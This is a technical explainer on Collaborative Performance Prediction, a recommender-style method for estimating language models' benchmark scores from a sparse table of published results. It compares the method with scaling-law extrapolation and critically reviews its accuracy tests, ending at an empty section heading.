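# Collaborative Performance Prediction: estimating a language model's benchmark scores from other models' results

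## Two ways to estimate a benchmark score without running the test

Collaborative Performance Prediction (CPP) estimates a large language model's score on a test it hasn't taken. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea from recommender systems that suggest films. They collected the published scores of many models on many tests in one table and used the pattern in the filled cells to estimate the empty ones. The older method tracks how scores change as models in a single family get larger, then extends that trend.

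A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For example, GSM8K consists of school-level maths word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model's score is usually the share of items it gets right, on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

Developers now publish dozens of benchmark scores with each new model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports 40 for Qwen3.5 and 43 for Kimi K2.5. These are a small part of the testing behind a release. Engineers run the same benchmarks repeatedly during development to compare training settings, and customers run more afterwards to find out which model suits their work. A forecast is most useful before training starts, when there is no model to test. According to *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), developers could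 use one to choose data and training recipes for the tasks they care about, and safety teams could use one to anticipate the size at which a model acquires a dangerous capability.

People ask for predictions both for existing models that have not been tested on a benchmark and for models that do not exist yet.

### What a test costs

Zhang and colleagues begin their case with cost, writing that testing one model on certain benchmarks often takes over $10,000 and over 4,000 GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip that runs these models). They took the figures from HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford University, but the "and" should be "or" because the figures belong to different models. The cost table in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, a commercial model with a price per use, and 4,200 GPU hours for BLOOM, an open model that the evaluators ran on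 their own hardware. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) use "or" in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. Both figures are also from the top of the range. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cheapest commercial model in HELM at $85.

The general point has held up better than the numbers. Many newer benchmarks test a model as an agent, which takes many steps with software tools on every task, and each step costs money. One run of GAIA, a test of general assistant work, can cost $2,829 according to Hugging Face, and one run of PaperBench, where the agent replicates machine-learning papers, can cost about $9,500. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports more than $2,200 for a single pass over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-engineering tasks, with the most expensive model in its comparison. Question-and-answer tests can be expensive too. In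 June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of running Claude Fable 5 through Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, at about $2,200. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $500 per model-benchmark pair. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times, to average out luck, would cost $320,000.

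One way to reduce the computation a benchmark needs is to ask fewer questions. Perlitz and colleagues could often cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 or more with little loss of reliability. Agent benchmarks shrink far less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in the work that Hugging Face cites. Someone must still have the model and run it on the shorter test.

### Extending a curve

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of those resources is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (word pieces) in its training text. For Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, this gives $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Scaling-law extrapolation fits a curve of performance against compute or model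 size on small models, then extends the curve to predict a larger model's performance.

Zhang and colleagues give two versions of the curve. The classic one concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

$$\log(L_m) \approx \omega_f \log(C_m) + b_f$$

Here $L_m$ is the loss of model $m$ and $C_m$ is its training compute. The subscript $f$ stands for the model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer built with much the same recipe, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. Each family has its own slope $\omega_f$ and intercept $b_f$. Because the logarithm of the loss is linear in the logarithm of compute, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. With a slope of −0.05, that factor is about 0.89, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11%.

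Benchmark scores need a different curve, because they cannot go below 0 or above 1:

$$\sigma^{-1}(S_m) \approx \omega_f \log(C_m) + b_f$$

$S_m$ is the score on a 0 to 1 scale, and $\sigma^{-1}(S) = \ln\frac{S}{1-S}$ is its logit. The logit is 0 at a score of 0.5, and it approaches infinity as the score approaches 1 and minus infinity as the score approaches 0. A straight line in logits is therefore an S-shaped curve in scores, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

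If a family's models score 0.30 at $10^{22}$ operations and 0.50 at $10^{23}$, the logits are −0.85 and 0, so the line rises by 0.85 for each factor of ten. At $10^{24}$ it reaches 0.85, which converts back to a score of about 0.70. A straight line through the raw scores also gives 0.70 there, but the two estimates diverge at larger scales. At $10^{26}$ the logit line gives 0.93, while the line through the raw scores gives 1.10, which is above the maximum possible score of 1.

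The line's predictions are unreliable when small models score near the bottom of the curve, as most do on hard benchmarks. Suppose two small models score 0.01 at $10^{21}$ and 0.02 at $10^{22}$. The line then gives about 0.08 at $10^{24}$. If the smaller model had scored 0.005 instead, a difference of one answer on a 200-question test, the line would give 0.25.

van Adrichem and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used Delphi, a ladder of open research models with steadily increasing compute, whose largest member took $10^{23}$ operations to train and scored 25.9% on GSM8K. A standard curve through the models of up to $10^{20}$ operations fell 13 percentage points short of that. Adding every model up to $10^{22}$ barely helped, and the forecast was still 12 points too low. Over several families and three benchmarks on which small models do badly, the standard method had a median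 error of 21 points. The remedy in *Hinted Scaling Laws* is to make the test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. Even weak models then score above zero, and the researchers fit one joint law to compute and the amount of help. Reading that law off at zero help cut the median error to 4.3 points.

The plain method has a better record where models already score well above zero. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple law predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that such a law has worked when the models share a single training recipe and do better than chance on the task. These conditions suit hardly anyone except developers with their own series of small models of increasing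 size.

### The case against going family by family

Zhang and colleagues raise three objections to this method. First, it requires knowing the training compute, which developers of closed models often don't disclose, and getting enough points for a curve can mean training extra models. Second, each curve applies to only one model family and one metric, so Llama 2 needs one slope and intercept for MMLU and another pair for GSM8K. Third, the method ignores information from other models and benchmarks.

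Given the second complaint, a forecaster can either pay for more training runs or make do with the models a family already has, commonly three to five. Fitting two coefficients to three points leaves almost no data to check whether a line is the right shape.

Secrecy about compute is mainly a problem for outsiders. A laboratory forecasting its own next model knows the compute, and may well train small versions anyway. Disclosure would not fully solve the problem for outsiders. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that instruction tuning and similar work after the main training run can shift scores substantially while the pretraining compute stays the same. The complaint about neglected evidence applies to insiders too. A developer who has run ten relevant benchmarks on a new model cannot use those scores in the formula to predict the eleventh.

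### Filling in a table

The alternative starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. A cell is empty unless somebody has published that model's score on that benchmark, and most cells are empty. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public results in May 2026, they found 4,493 scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the 59,408 cells.

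Film services have the same problem, since no customer has rated more than a sliver of the catalogue. Their standard answer is collaborative filtering, which predicts an unknown rating from the pattern of known ratings by other people. It rests on the assumption that people who agreed about many films in the past will mostly agree about the next one. Put models in place of customers and benchmarks in place of films, and the assumption becomes that models with similar rows behave alike on tests that only some of them have taken. An invented example shows the reasoning:

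| | Maths | Coding | Knowledge | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Model C | 60 | 50 | 70 | ? |

Model C scored halfway between A and B on every test it has taken, so 75 is a reasonable estimate of its reading score. This estimate requires no information about the models' compute, and the three models may come from different companies. Real methods also rely on similarities between models' scores, but they learn a short list of numbers for each model and each benchmark instead of comparing rows by eye.

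Collaborative prediction also shares a well-known weakness of recommender systems. A recommender can't compare a new customer with others until that customer has rated something, and the same is true of a model with no scores. Predicting the scores of a model that does not exist yet therefore requires information beyond the table, such as the model's planned size. Once the model can be tested, a few scores can link it to the others.

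### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed an approach between the two in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, six months before CPP appeared at a conference. They kept the link to compute but fitted the curve across model families.

They began with a table of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, with less than 1% of the scores missing. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the differences between models. One combination explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%. The largest is close to a general average of all the benchmarks, another gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the last mostly reflects programming.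 The best reason to think that missing scores could be estimated from the rest of a table is that so few numbers describe so many scores.

Ruan and colleagues treat these combinations as measures of capability. Writing $z_m$ for the capability measures of model $m$, and using scores where they use errors (which only flips the signs), their scheme has two steps:

$$z_m \approx \theta_f \log(C_m) + \nu_f$$

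$$\sigma^{-1}(S_m) \approx \beta^{\top} z_m + \alpha$$

The upper equation relates compute to capability, and its coefficients carry the subscript $f$ because some model families gain more capability from the same compute than others. In the data, this relation was close to linear within each family, with $R^2$ above 0.9 for the main measure (1 would be a perfect fit). The lower equation relates capability to the score on a new benchmark, and its coefficients have no subscript because they are the same for every family. Substituting the upper equation into the lower gives the ordinary scaling law for a single family, so the scheme generalises that law.

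Suppose family A reaches a given capability at $10^{22}$ operations and family B only at $10^{23}$. Their scores on a new benchmark form two separate curves with a few points each when plotted against compute, but a single curve when plotted against capability, so all the points help to fix its shape. This is Ruan and colleagues' main argument against working family by family. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep rise looks like a sudden jump, and some abilities may have been called "emergent" (appearing abruptly at a certain size) because there were no points in between.

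The researchers tested the scheme by fitting it on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicting the scores of the other 30. On four tasks often described as emergent (with a lower cut-off for the two arithmetic ones), the predictions were much more accurate than those from compute alone. The researchers also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and compared them that September with the results of 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves still fit. This is stronger evidence than any split of old data, because nobody could have tuned the method to models that had not been released.

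CPP has little advantage over this work in handling closed models, though Zhang and colleagues claim one. Only the upper line needs compute, and the method can skip it for a closed model that has scores on the standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks this way, from weaker models. Their method does require nearly complete scores on the same benchmarks for every model, and a separate fit for each new benchmark it predicts.

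CPP uses whatever public scores are available instead of a panel, even if some are missing. It learns from them a numerical profile of each of 72 models and 29 benchmarks. It can also use published facts, such as a model's parameter count or the number of examples in a benchmark's prompt. Qiyuan Zhang and Chen Ma of City University of Hong Kong and Fuyuan Lyu and Xue Liu of McGill University presented it in November 2024 in Miami at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

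## How Collaborative Performance Prediction is built and fitted

### The table of scores

According to their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues took the scores from three leaderboards, 55 papers and technical reports, and 31 model cards (the fact sheets that developers release with a model). The resulting matrix covers 72 models and 29 benchmarks, and about 1,170 of its 2,088 cells (56%) hold a score. The models include a version of DeepMind's Gopher with 44 million parameters, Google's PaLM with 540 billion, and closed models such as GPT-4. The newest models, including Llama 3 and Claude 3, are from the spring of 2024.

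The 29 columns cover 22 different tests, the number given on the slides, because some tests appear in several versions. Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, has four columns because developers report it with 0, 1, 5 or 64 solved examples in the prompt. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has three, and two other tests have two each. A model's score with five examples is strong evidence of its score with one, so these columns make prediction easier than 29 separate tests would. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged such near-duplicates in their 2026 table for this reason.

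Each cell holds one number, although published scores often differ. Zhang and colleagues found that scores for the same model on the same test typically vary within a range of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, because testers use different prompts, model versions and numbers of questions. Where sources conflicted, they preferred the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face ran open models under a common set-up. Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred the developer's release post and ranked leaderboards last, though they warn that developers' figures may be flattering. They also note that changing only the testing software can shift a score by more than 5 points out of 100. Leaderboard scores are more comparable, but developers' reports cover many models and tests that a leaderboard leaves out.

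Neither rule removes the disagreement between published scores. If two laboratories publish 0.62 and 0.70 for the same cell and the table keeps 0.70, a prediction of 0.62 counts as an error of 0.08.

The scores aren't missing at random, because developers choose which results to report. MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag have many scores, while RACE, a reading test drawn from school exams, has few. The Llama models also have more scores than the Gopher models. As a result, the models and tests with the most missing scores have the least evidence for estimating them.

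### Matrix factorization

The simpler of CPP's two methods is matrix factorization. It gives each model $i$ a list of $d$ numbers, $p_i$, and each benchmark $j$ a list of the same length, $q_j$. These numbers are the latent factors. The estimated score is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = p_i^{\top} q_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{ik}\, q_{jk}$$

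A computer starts with random values for all the lists and adjusts them to make the squared errors on the known scores as small as possible:

$$\min_{P,Q} \sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} \left(s_{ij} - p_i^{\top} q_j\right)^2$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the full sets of model and benchmark lists, $s_{ij}$ is the published score, and $\Omega$ is the set of filled cells. The sum includes only filled cells, so the method does not treat empty cells as scores of zero.

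An invented table with a single latent factor is small enough to solve by hand:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.75 | ? |

If the benchmarks have the numbers 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, and models A and B have the numbers 0.4 and 0.6, then multiplying a model's number by a benchmark's number gives the score in the table. Model C's number must be 0.5, because 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which are its two known scores. The prediction for its missing score is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

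The computer finds these numbers by making small corrections. Suppose it already has the right numbers for the benchmarks but has set C's number at 0.30. Its prediction for benchmark 1 is then 0.30, which is 0.20 too low. With a learning rate (which controls the size of each step) of 0.01, correcting for that one score raises C's number by 2 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.004, to 0.304. Thousands of such steps bring it close to 0.5.

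Doubling every model's number and halving every benchmark's would give the same scores, so the value 0.5 doesn't measure anything inside model C. The inner product also has no upper limit. For example, a model that scored 0.80 on benchmark 1 would get a prediction of 1.20 on benchmark 2.

The estimate for C assumes that its developer did not prepare it specially for benchmark 3. If the developer had trained C on thousands of similar problems, its real score might be 0.60, and the prediction would be 0.35 too low. This training would not show in C's other two scores. A second latent factor for such preparation would help only if C had a score on another test where the same training raises scores.

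This kind of preparation is common. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K, two of the benchmarks in the CPP table. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then gave all the models the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or maths problems, and the gap disappeared. They attribute the gap to newer models having already been trained on these types of task, which is different from having seen the test questions themselves. They cite Qwen, whose developers mixed instruction data into its main training, and Gemma and Llama 3, whose developers chose training data partly by its effect on benchmarks. All three families are in the CPP table.

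A table of scores can reveal training that improves results on several tests. If training on school maths raises scores on both GSM8K and the harder test MATH, a high score on one raises the estimate for the other. Training that helps on only one test is harder to detect this way.

*Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training every model on each benchmark's practice data. One underlying dimension explained 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after this training. Among Qwen models alone, it explained 93%. This is evidence that differences in how well models were prepared for each benchmark account for much of the variation that a single factor misses. CPP has to work with published scores, so it needs more than one latent factor, and some of the extra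 factors may reflect models' prior training more than their capacity to learn.

The number of factors a table can support depends on its size. CPP uses ten for each of 72 models and 29 benchmarks, so it fits 1,010 numbers to the about 1,110 scores left after the researchers set some aside for testing. A model with eight known scores has more factors than scores, so the method can match all eight exactly and still predict the rest badly. The usual protection against this is a penalty for large values, which the published loss doesn't include. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, whose method has such a penalty, found that the error on held-out scores in their newer table was lowest with two factors and rose with more.

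### A neural network in place of the inner product

CPP's other method, neural collaborative filtering, keeps the latent factors but feeds them into a small neural network:

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\left(p_i, q_j, [e_{v_i}, e_{v_j}]\right)$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a network that computes several rounds of weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function after each. The optional terms in square brackets hold design factors, which are published facts about the model and the benchmark. Training adjusts the network's weights and the latent factors together to reduce the average squared error.

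The network can represent relationships that an inner product can't. An inner product adds up a separate contribution from each ability, so enough of one ability always makes up for a lack of another. A network could learn that mathematical skill adds little to the score until a language model can follow the question.

That flexibility requires data. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiments that had made the neural method popular for recommending films and images. A carefully tuned inner product beat the plain network in every comparison. They also found that a network needs many examples to learn to approximate an inner product, and they recommend the simpler method unless the dataset is large or the lists of latent factors are very short. CPP's dataset is tiny by those standards. Its network still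 had smaller score errors than its matrix factorization, but the comparison may favor the network because the matrix factorization formula in the CPP paper lacks two features of Rendle and colleagues' inner product. These are a penalty on large values and separate offsets for each user and item, which can represent a film's popularity without using up a latent factor.

Zhang and colleagues tried the network in three versions. One used only the latent factors, another added the design factors, and the third used design factors alone:

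$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\left(e_{v_i}, e_{v_j}\right)$$

Only the versions with design factors can distinguish between untested models, because training adjusts a model's latent factors using prediction errors, and an untested model has no scores from which to compute them.

The researchers used 10 latent factors, a learning rate of 0.01 and 250,000 iterations. For the main comparison, they held back a random 5% of the known scores, about 58, and repeated the procedure with five random splits.

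### The design factors

The descriptions consist of 12 facts about each model and four about each benchmark:

| | As a quantity | As a category |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training data size, parameter count, GPU hours, training compute, number of layers, number of attention heads, key/value size, bottleneck activation size, carbon emissions | Model family, context window, batch size |
| Benchmark | None | Targeted ability, task family, output format, number of examples in the prompt |

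The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Batch size is the amount of text a model processes between parameter updates during training. Attention heads, key/value size and bottleneck activation size describe the dimensions of the model's internal parts.

A quantity enters the network as a number, which preserves the fact that 70 billion parameters is more than 13 billion. For a category, each distinct value gets its own short list of learned numbers. Context window is treated as a category, so 2,048 and 4,096 tokens are two separate labels, and nothing built into the network represents the fact that one is twice the other. If a new model has a context window or family that no earlier model had, the network has learned nothing about that label.

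Developers leave out many of these facts, especially GPU hours and carbon emissions, and Zhang and colleagues entered missing values as zero. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's parameter count, so one of the strongest models in the table is recorded as having fewer parameters than the smallest Gopher model. The network can learn that zero often means a strong model whose developer did not disclose its size, but then the input no longer describes size alone. A separate yes-or-no input for "not disclosed" would keep size and disclosure separate.

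### Which design factors the predictor relies on

To find out which facts the network uses, Zhang and colleagues calculated Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. In this case the participants are design factors and the proceeds are a reduction in prediction error. The share of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

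$N$ is the full set of factors, $S$ is any combination that leaves out factor $i$, and $v(S)$ measures how well the predictor does using only the factors in $S$. The term in brackets is the change in performance from adding factor $i$ to $S$. The fraction in front weights each combination by the probability that exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$ when all the factors are added in random order.

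As an example with invented numbers, suppose the error is 0.10 when parameter count and training compute are both hidden, 0.06 when only one is visible, and 0.05 when both are visible. Revealing parameter count before compute lowers the error by 0.04, and revealing it after compute lowers the error by 0.01. Parameter count's share is the average of the two, 0.025, and compute's share is the same.

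Zhang and colleagues did this for all 4,096 combinations of the 12 model factors, using the version of the network with both latent and design factors. They masked a quantity by setting it to zero and a category by setting its learned numbers to zero, then recorded the change in error on the validation scores without retraining the network.

Training data size and parameter count mattered, as scaling laws suggest, but so did model family, context window and batch size. The most important benchmark factor was the ability being tested, such as reasoning. The researchers suggest that model family reflects data quality and architecture, that a larger context window helps a model understand long texts, and that a suitable batch size stabilizes training. They conclude that performance prediction should not rely only on the quantities in scaling laws.

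That conclusion about prediction is reasonable, but the explanations are much weaker, partly because of how the masking works. Zero already stands for a missing value, so the network receives the same input whether Llama 2 70B's parameter count is masked or its developer refused to disclose it. Masking also creates descriptions of impossible models, such as one with 70 billion parameters and no layers. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, warn that the results then depend on how a predictor behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

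Some of the apparent importance of family, context window and batch size may come from how they are encoded and masked. These three additions to the usual scaling factors are the only model factors entered as categories. The network learns a separate set of numbers for each value of a category, and an unusual batch size can identify a family almost as well as its name. The researchers also mask categories differently from quantities. Entering context window and batch size as quantities would be a simple way to check.

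The shares are also hard to interpret when factors overlap. Training compute is almost determined by parameter count and training tokens, and GPU hours and carbon emissions rise with it. In the example above, parameter count would have received a share of 0.04 instead of 0.025 if nobody had recorded compute. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that adding an exact copy of one input can change the shares of all the others, even though the predictions stay the same. A low share for one of several overlapping measures of size is therefore poor evidence that size is unimportant.

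Even a perfect measure of which factors the predictor uses would not show what causes higher scores. Model family stands in for everything a developer did that the table doesn't record, including how it filtered its data. Context window partly stands in for release date, since Llama's grew from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192 over three generations while much else about the models changed. Most of the benchmarks use short questions that fit in the smallest of those windows, so a larger window can hardly explain better scores on them.

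*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that design factors help prediction, using richer data. It describes 92 open models, including the kinds of text each was trained on, and predicts their scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding these details to parameter count and training tokens reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On GSM8K, the average error fell from 6.0 points to 5.1.

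Their ranking of the factors looks different, however. Parameter count and training tokens had a strong influence throughout, and the most important additional factor was the share of code in the training data. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects. CPP's 12 model factors include the amount of training data but not its composition, which is probably one reason model family appears so important in CPP.

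Liu and colleagues also used Shapley values, but they say that causal claims need experiments, so they trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures of text. The results largely agreed with their analysis, which found that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone and 15 to 25% is best for a balance between language and coding. The CPP study has no comparable experiment that changes only the context window or batch size, so its Shapley values are a better guide to which facts to collect about a model than to how to train one.

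## How accurate the 2024 predictions were, and what the tests leave out

### Hiding scores at random

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues obtained these results on the hidden 5% of scores, averaged over the five random splits. Errors are in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error | Exact rank | Within-two rank rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 9.5 | 14.7 | 44% | 83% |
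| Neural collaborative filtering | 8.9 | 12.6 | 42% | 85% |
| The same with design factors | 7.9 | 11.2 | 45% | 85% |
| Design factors alone | 8.6 | 13.2 | 33% | 84% |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and true scores. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared gap, so a few large misses raise it more. If the errors followed a bell curve, the root mean squared error would be about 1.25 times the mean absolute error. Here it is 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, so most predictions were closer than the averages suggest and some were far off.

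The order of the methods is tentative. The mean absolute errors of matrix factorization and the plain network differ by only 0.5 points, but their standard deviations across the five selections were about 1.7 and 1.8 points. The gap would mean more if both methods had predicted the same hidden cells and the network had the lower error each time, but the researchers don't report results for individual selections. The 1.6-point lead of the network with design factors over matrix factorization is more convincing.

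An error of 7.9 points is close to the 10-point disagreement between published scores, so even a much better predictor could not remove the error entirely. The disagreement also means that a model predicted to score 5 points above another may well score below it.

The researchers also tested how accuracy depends on density, the share of cells that hold a score. They removed between 10% and 80% of the known scores from training, which lowered the density from about 50% to 11%, and kept the same hidden test scores throughout. As density fell, errors grew and the method predicted fewer ranks exactly, especially below 40%.

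At a density of about 50%, the share of ranks predicted exactly rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that removing some scores may have removed noise. Chance is a simpler explanation, since one prediction out of 58 changes the share by 1.7 percentage points.

"Collaborative Performance Prediction" also tested how removing each model affected predictions for the others. Models from the same family tended to have similar effects, as did models of similar size. Some models' scores appeared to add mostly noise. Benchmarks that require reasoning, such as GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, also had similar effects to one another. A prediction therefore depends partly on whether the table of scores includes closely related models and benchmarks.

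### What stays visible when a score is hidden

Hiding scores at random usually leaves those related scores visible. For example, when the researchers hide a model's score in one of the four Natural Questions columns, each of its published scores in the other three has a 95% chance of staying visible.

The version with design factors alone also benefits from training on a model's other scores. It doesn't receive the model's name, but a family and a parameter count are usually enough to identify a model. If the network has trained on 15 scores for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it can learn how well a model with that family and size performs. Its error of 8.6 points therefore doesn't measure how well published facts predict the performance of a model with no scores.

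The tests also hide scores at random, regardless of date. Llama 3's scores from 2024 can therefore help predict a score for the original LLaMA from 2023, although nobody forecasting in 2023 could have used them.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, had already measured how much such hints can help. They used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. The results cover 51 models from six families, with up to five solved examples in the prompt. When they hid results at random, a small neural network predicted them with a root mean squared error of 5.0 points and an $R^2$ of 0.95. They note that this test is fairly easy, because the predictor may be given a model's results with one and three examples when it estimates the result with two.

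A harder test hid every result of some model families on some of the tasks, across all model sizes and numbers of examples. The predictor still had those families' results on other tasks and other families' results on the same tasks. A developer who has run part of a test suite on a new model family is in a similar position. The error rose to 8.4 points and $R^2$ fell to 0.86.

Matrix factorization lost most of its advantage in the harder test. Ye and colleagues compared it with a baseline that adds only two adjustments to the overall average, one for how strong the model is and one for how easy the task is. When scores were hidden at random, the errors were 9.9 points for matrix factorization and 12.2 for the baseline. In the harder test they were 13.2 and 13.8, so the learned interactions between models and tasks added little.

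Zhang and colleagues don't compare their predictor with a simple baseline, such as the average score on each benchmark. Suppose every model scores between 70 and 85 on a reading test. Someone who always guesses 77.5 will never be off by more than 7.5 points, so a predictor with an average error of 7.9 would do worse than that constant guess. On a mathematics test where scores run from 5 to 90, the same error would be impressive. The CPP table contains both kinds of test, so its overall error doesn't show how much the predictor improves on simple averages. The BIG-bench baseline's error of 12.2 points is similar to the plain CPP network's 12.6. The two aren't directly comparable because the data differ, but the baseline shows that a simple method can achieve errors of this size. Zeng and Papailiopoulos later included benchmark and model averages among the methods they compared.

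Ye and colleagues also tested predictions on BIG-bench by hiding all results of the largest GPT-3 model and, separately, of the largest PaLM model. $R^2$ was 0.70 for GPT-3 and 0.15 for PaLM, with errors of 13 and 27 points. When they used a tenth of the hidden PaLM results to choose the network's settings and decide when to stop training, without training on those results, $R^2$ on the rest rose to 0.57. Zhang and colleagues describe only training and validation scores, with no separate set for choosing settings. If they chose the number of latent factors or training steps using the validation scores, the errors they report are too low.

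### Large models with no scores or two

A more realistic test hides all of a model's scores, or all but two. Zhang and colleagues did this for 12 models, each the largest of its family in the table, using the network with design factors. In CPP-0, the predictor gets none of the model's scores, as if the model did not exist yet. In CPP-2, it gets two scores chosen at random and predicts the rest.

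| Model | Mean absolute error, CPP-0 | Mean absolute error, CPP-2 | Squared error, CPP-0 | Squared error, CPP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.8 | – | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0.056 | 0.017 |
| LLaMA 65B | 9.8 | 10.0 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| Luminous Supreme 70B | 20.1 | 10.8 | 0.061 | 0.015 |
| Pythia 12B | 11.2 | 10.9 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Yi 9B | 14.7 | 8.1 | 0.032 | 0.009 |
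| Baichuan 2 13B | 12.8 | 7.5 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 14B | 8.0 | 11.1 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| TigerBot 70B | 19.3 | 15.3 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 7B | 17.6 | 25.9 | 0.049 | 0.102 |
| Falcon 180B | 17.9 | 10.4 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Gopher 280B | 30.8 | 23.6 | 0.145 | 0.109 |

Absolute errors are in points, and squared errors are on the 0 to 1 scale. The entry for Llama 2 70B is missing because the paper mistakenly repeats the squared error there.

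Without seed scores, the method's absolute error averages 15.9 points over the 12 models, twice the 7.9 points it had when scores were hidden at random. The 15.9 figure is more relevant for a model that doesn't exist yet. Part of the error may arise because the network still takes an untested model's latent factors as input, although they are only random starting values.

Seed scores lowered the squared error for eight models and raised it for four. The improvements were large for Llama 3 70B and Luminous Supreme, while the error for Gemma 7B doubled. Two scores are very little evidence for setting ten latent factors, and an unusual pair can skew the predictions for all the other benchmarks. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the two seed scores are left out of the evaluation. For a model with seven known scores, this removes more than a quarter of them.

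### The scaling-law baseline

Zhang and colleagues compared these predictions with scaling-law extrapolation. Without seed scores, the scaling law had the lower squared error, although most of its predictions were close to 0.5. The researchers emphasize that CPP followed the differences between benchmarks better. A method can do this and still have a higher squared error. Suppose a model scores 0.30 on one test and 0.70 on another. Predicting 0.50 for both gives a squared error of 0.04. Predictions of 0.55 and 0.95 get the difference between the tests exactly right, but both are 0.25 too high, so their squared error is 0.0625.

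Seed scores can correct this kind of mistake because they show whether the predictions for a model are generally too high or too low. With two seed scores, CPP had a lower squared error than the scaling law. But the scaling law could not use those scores, so the comparison shows the benefit of having them more than the benefit of collaborative filtering. A fairer comparison would be with a method that starts from each benchmark's average and shifts all the predictions by how far the model scored above or below average on its two seed tests.

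The scaling-law baseline was also weak. It used parameter count instead of training compute, which matters mainly when a developer trains the models in a family on different amounts of text. The researchers fitted the curve to the smaller models in each family, restricting the slope to between 0.5 and 2 and the intercept to between −10 and −3, ranges they took from Ruan and colleagues.

Six of the 12 large models have only one smaller relative in the table, as Llama 3 70B has only the 8B version. A single point can't determine a slope, so the prediction depends largely on the preset ranges. If the 8B model scores 0.40, a slope of 0.5 for each factor of ten in size gives 0.52 for the 70B model, and a slope of 2 gives 0.81. A developer with a full series of small models could predict much better, so CPP's win with two seed scores is weak evidence of how it compares with a developer's own scaling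 laws.

### Reasoning tests and new benchmarks

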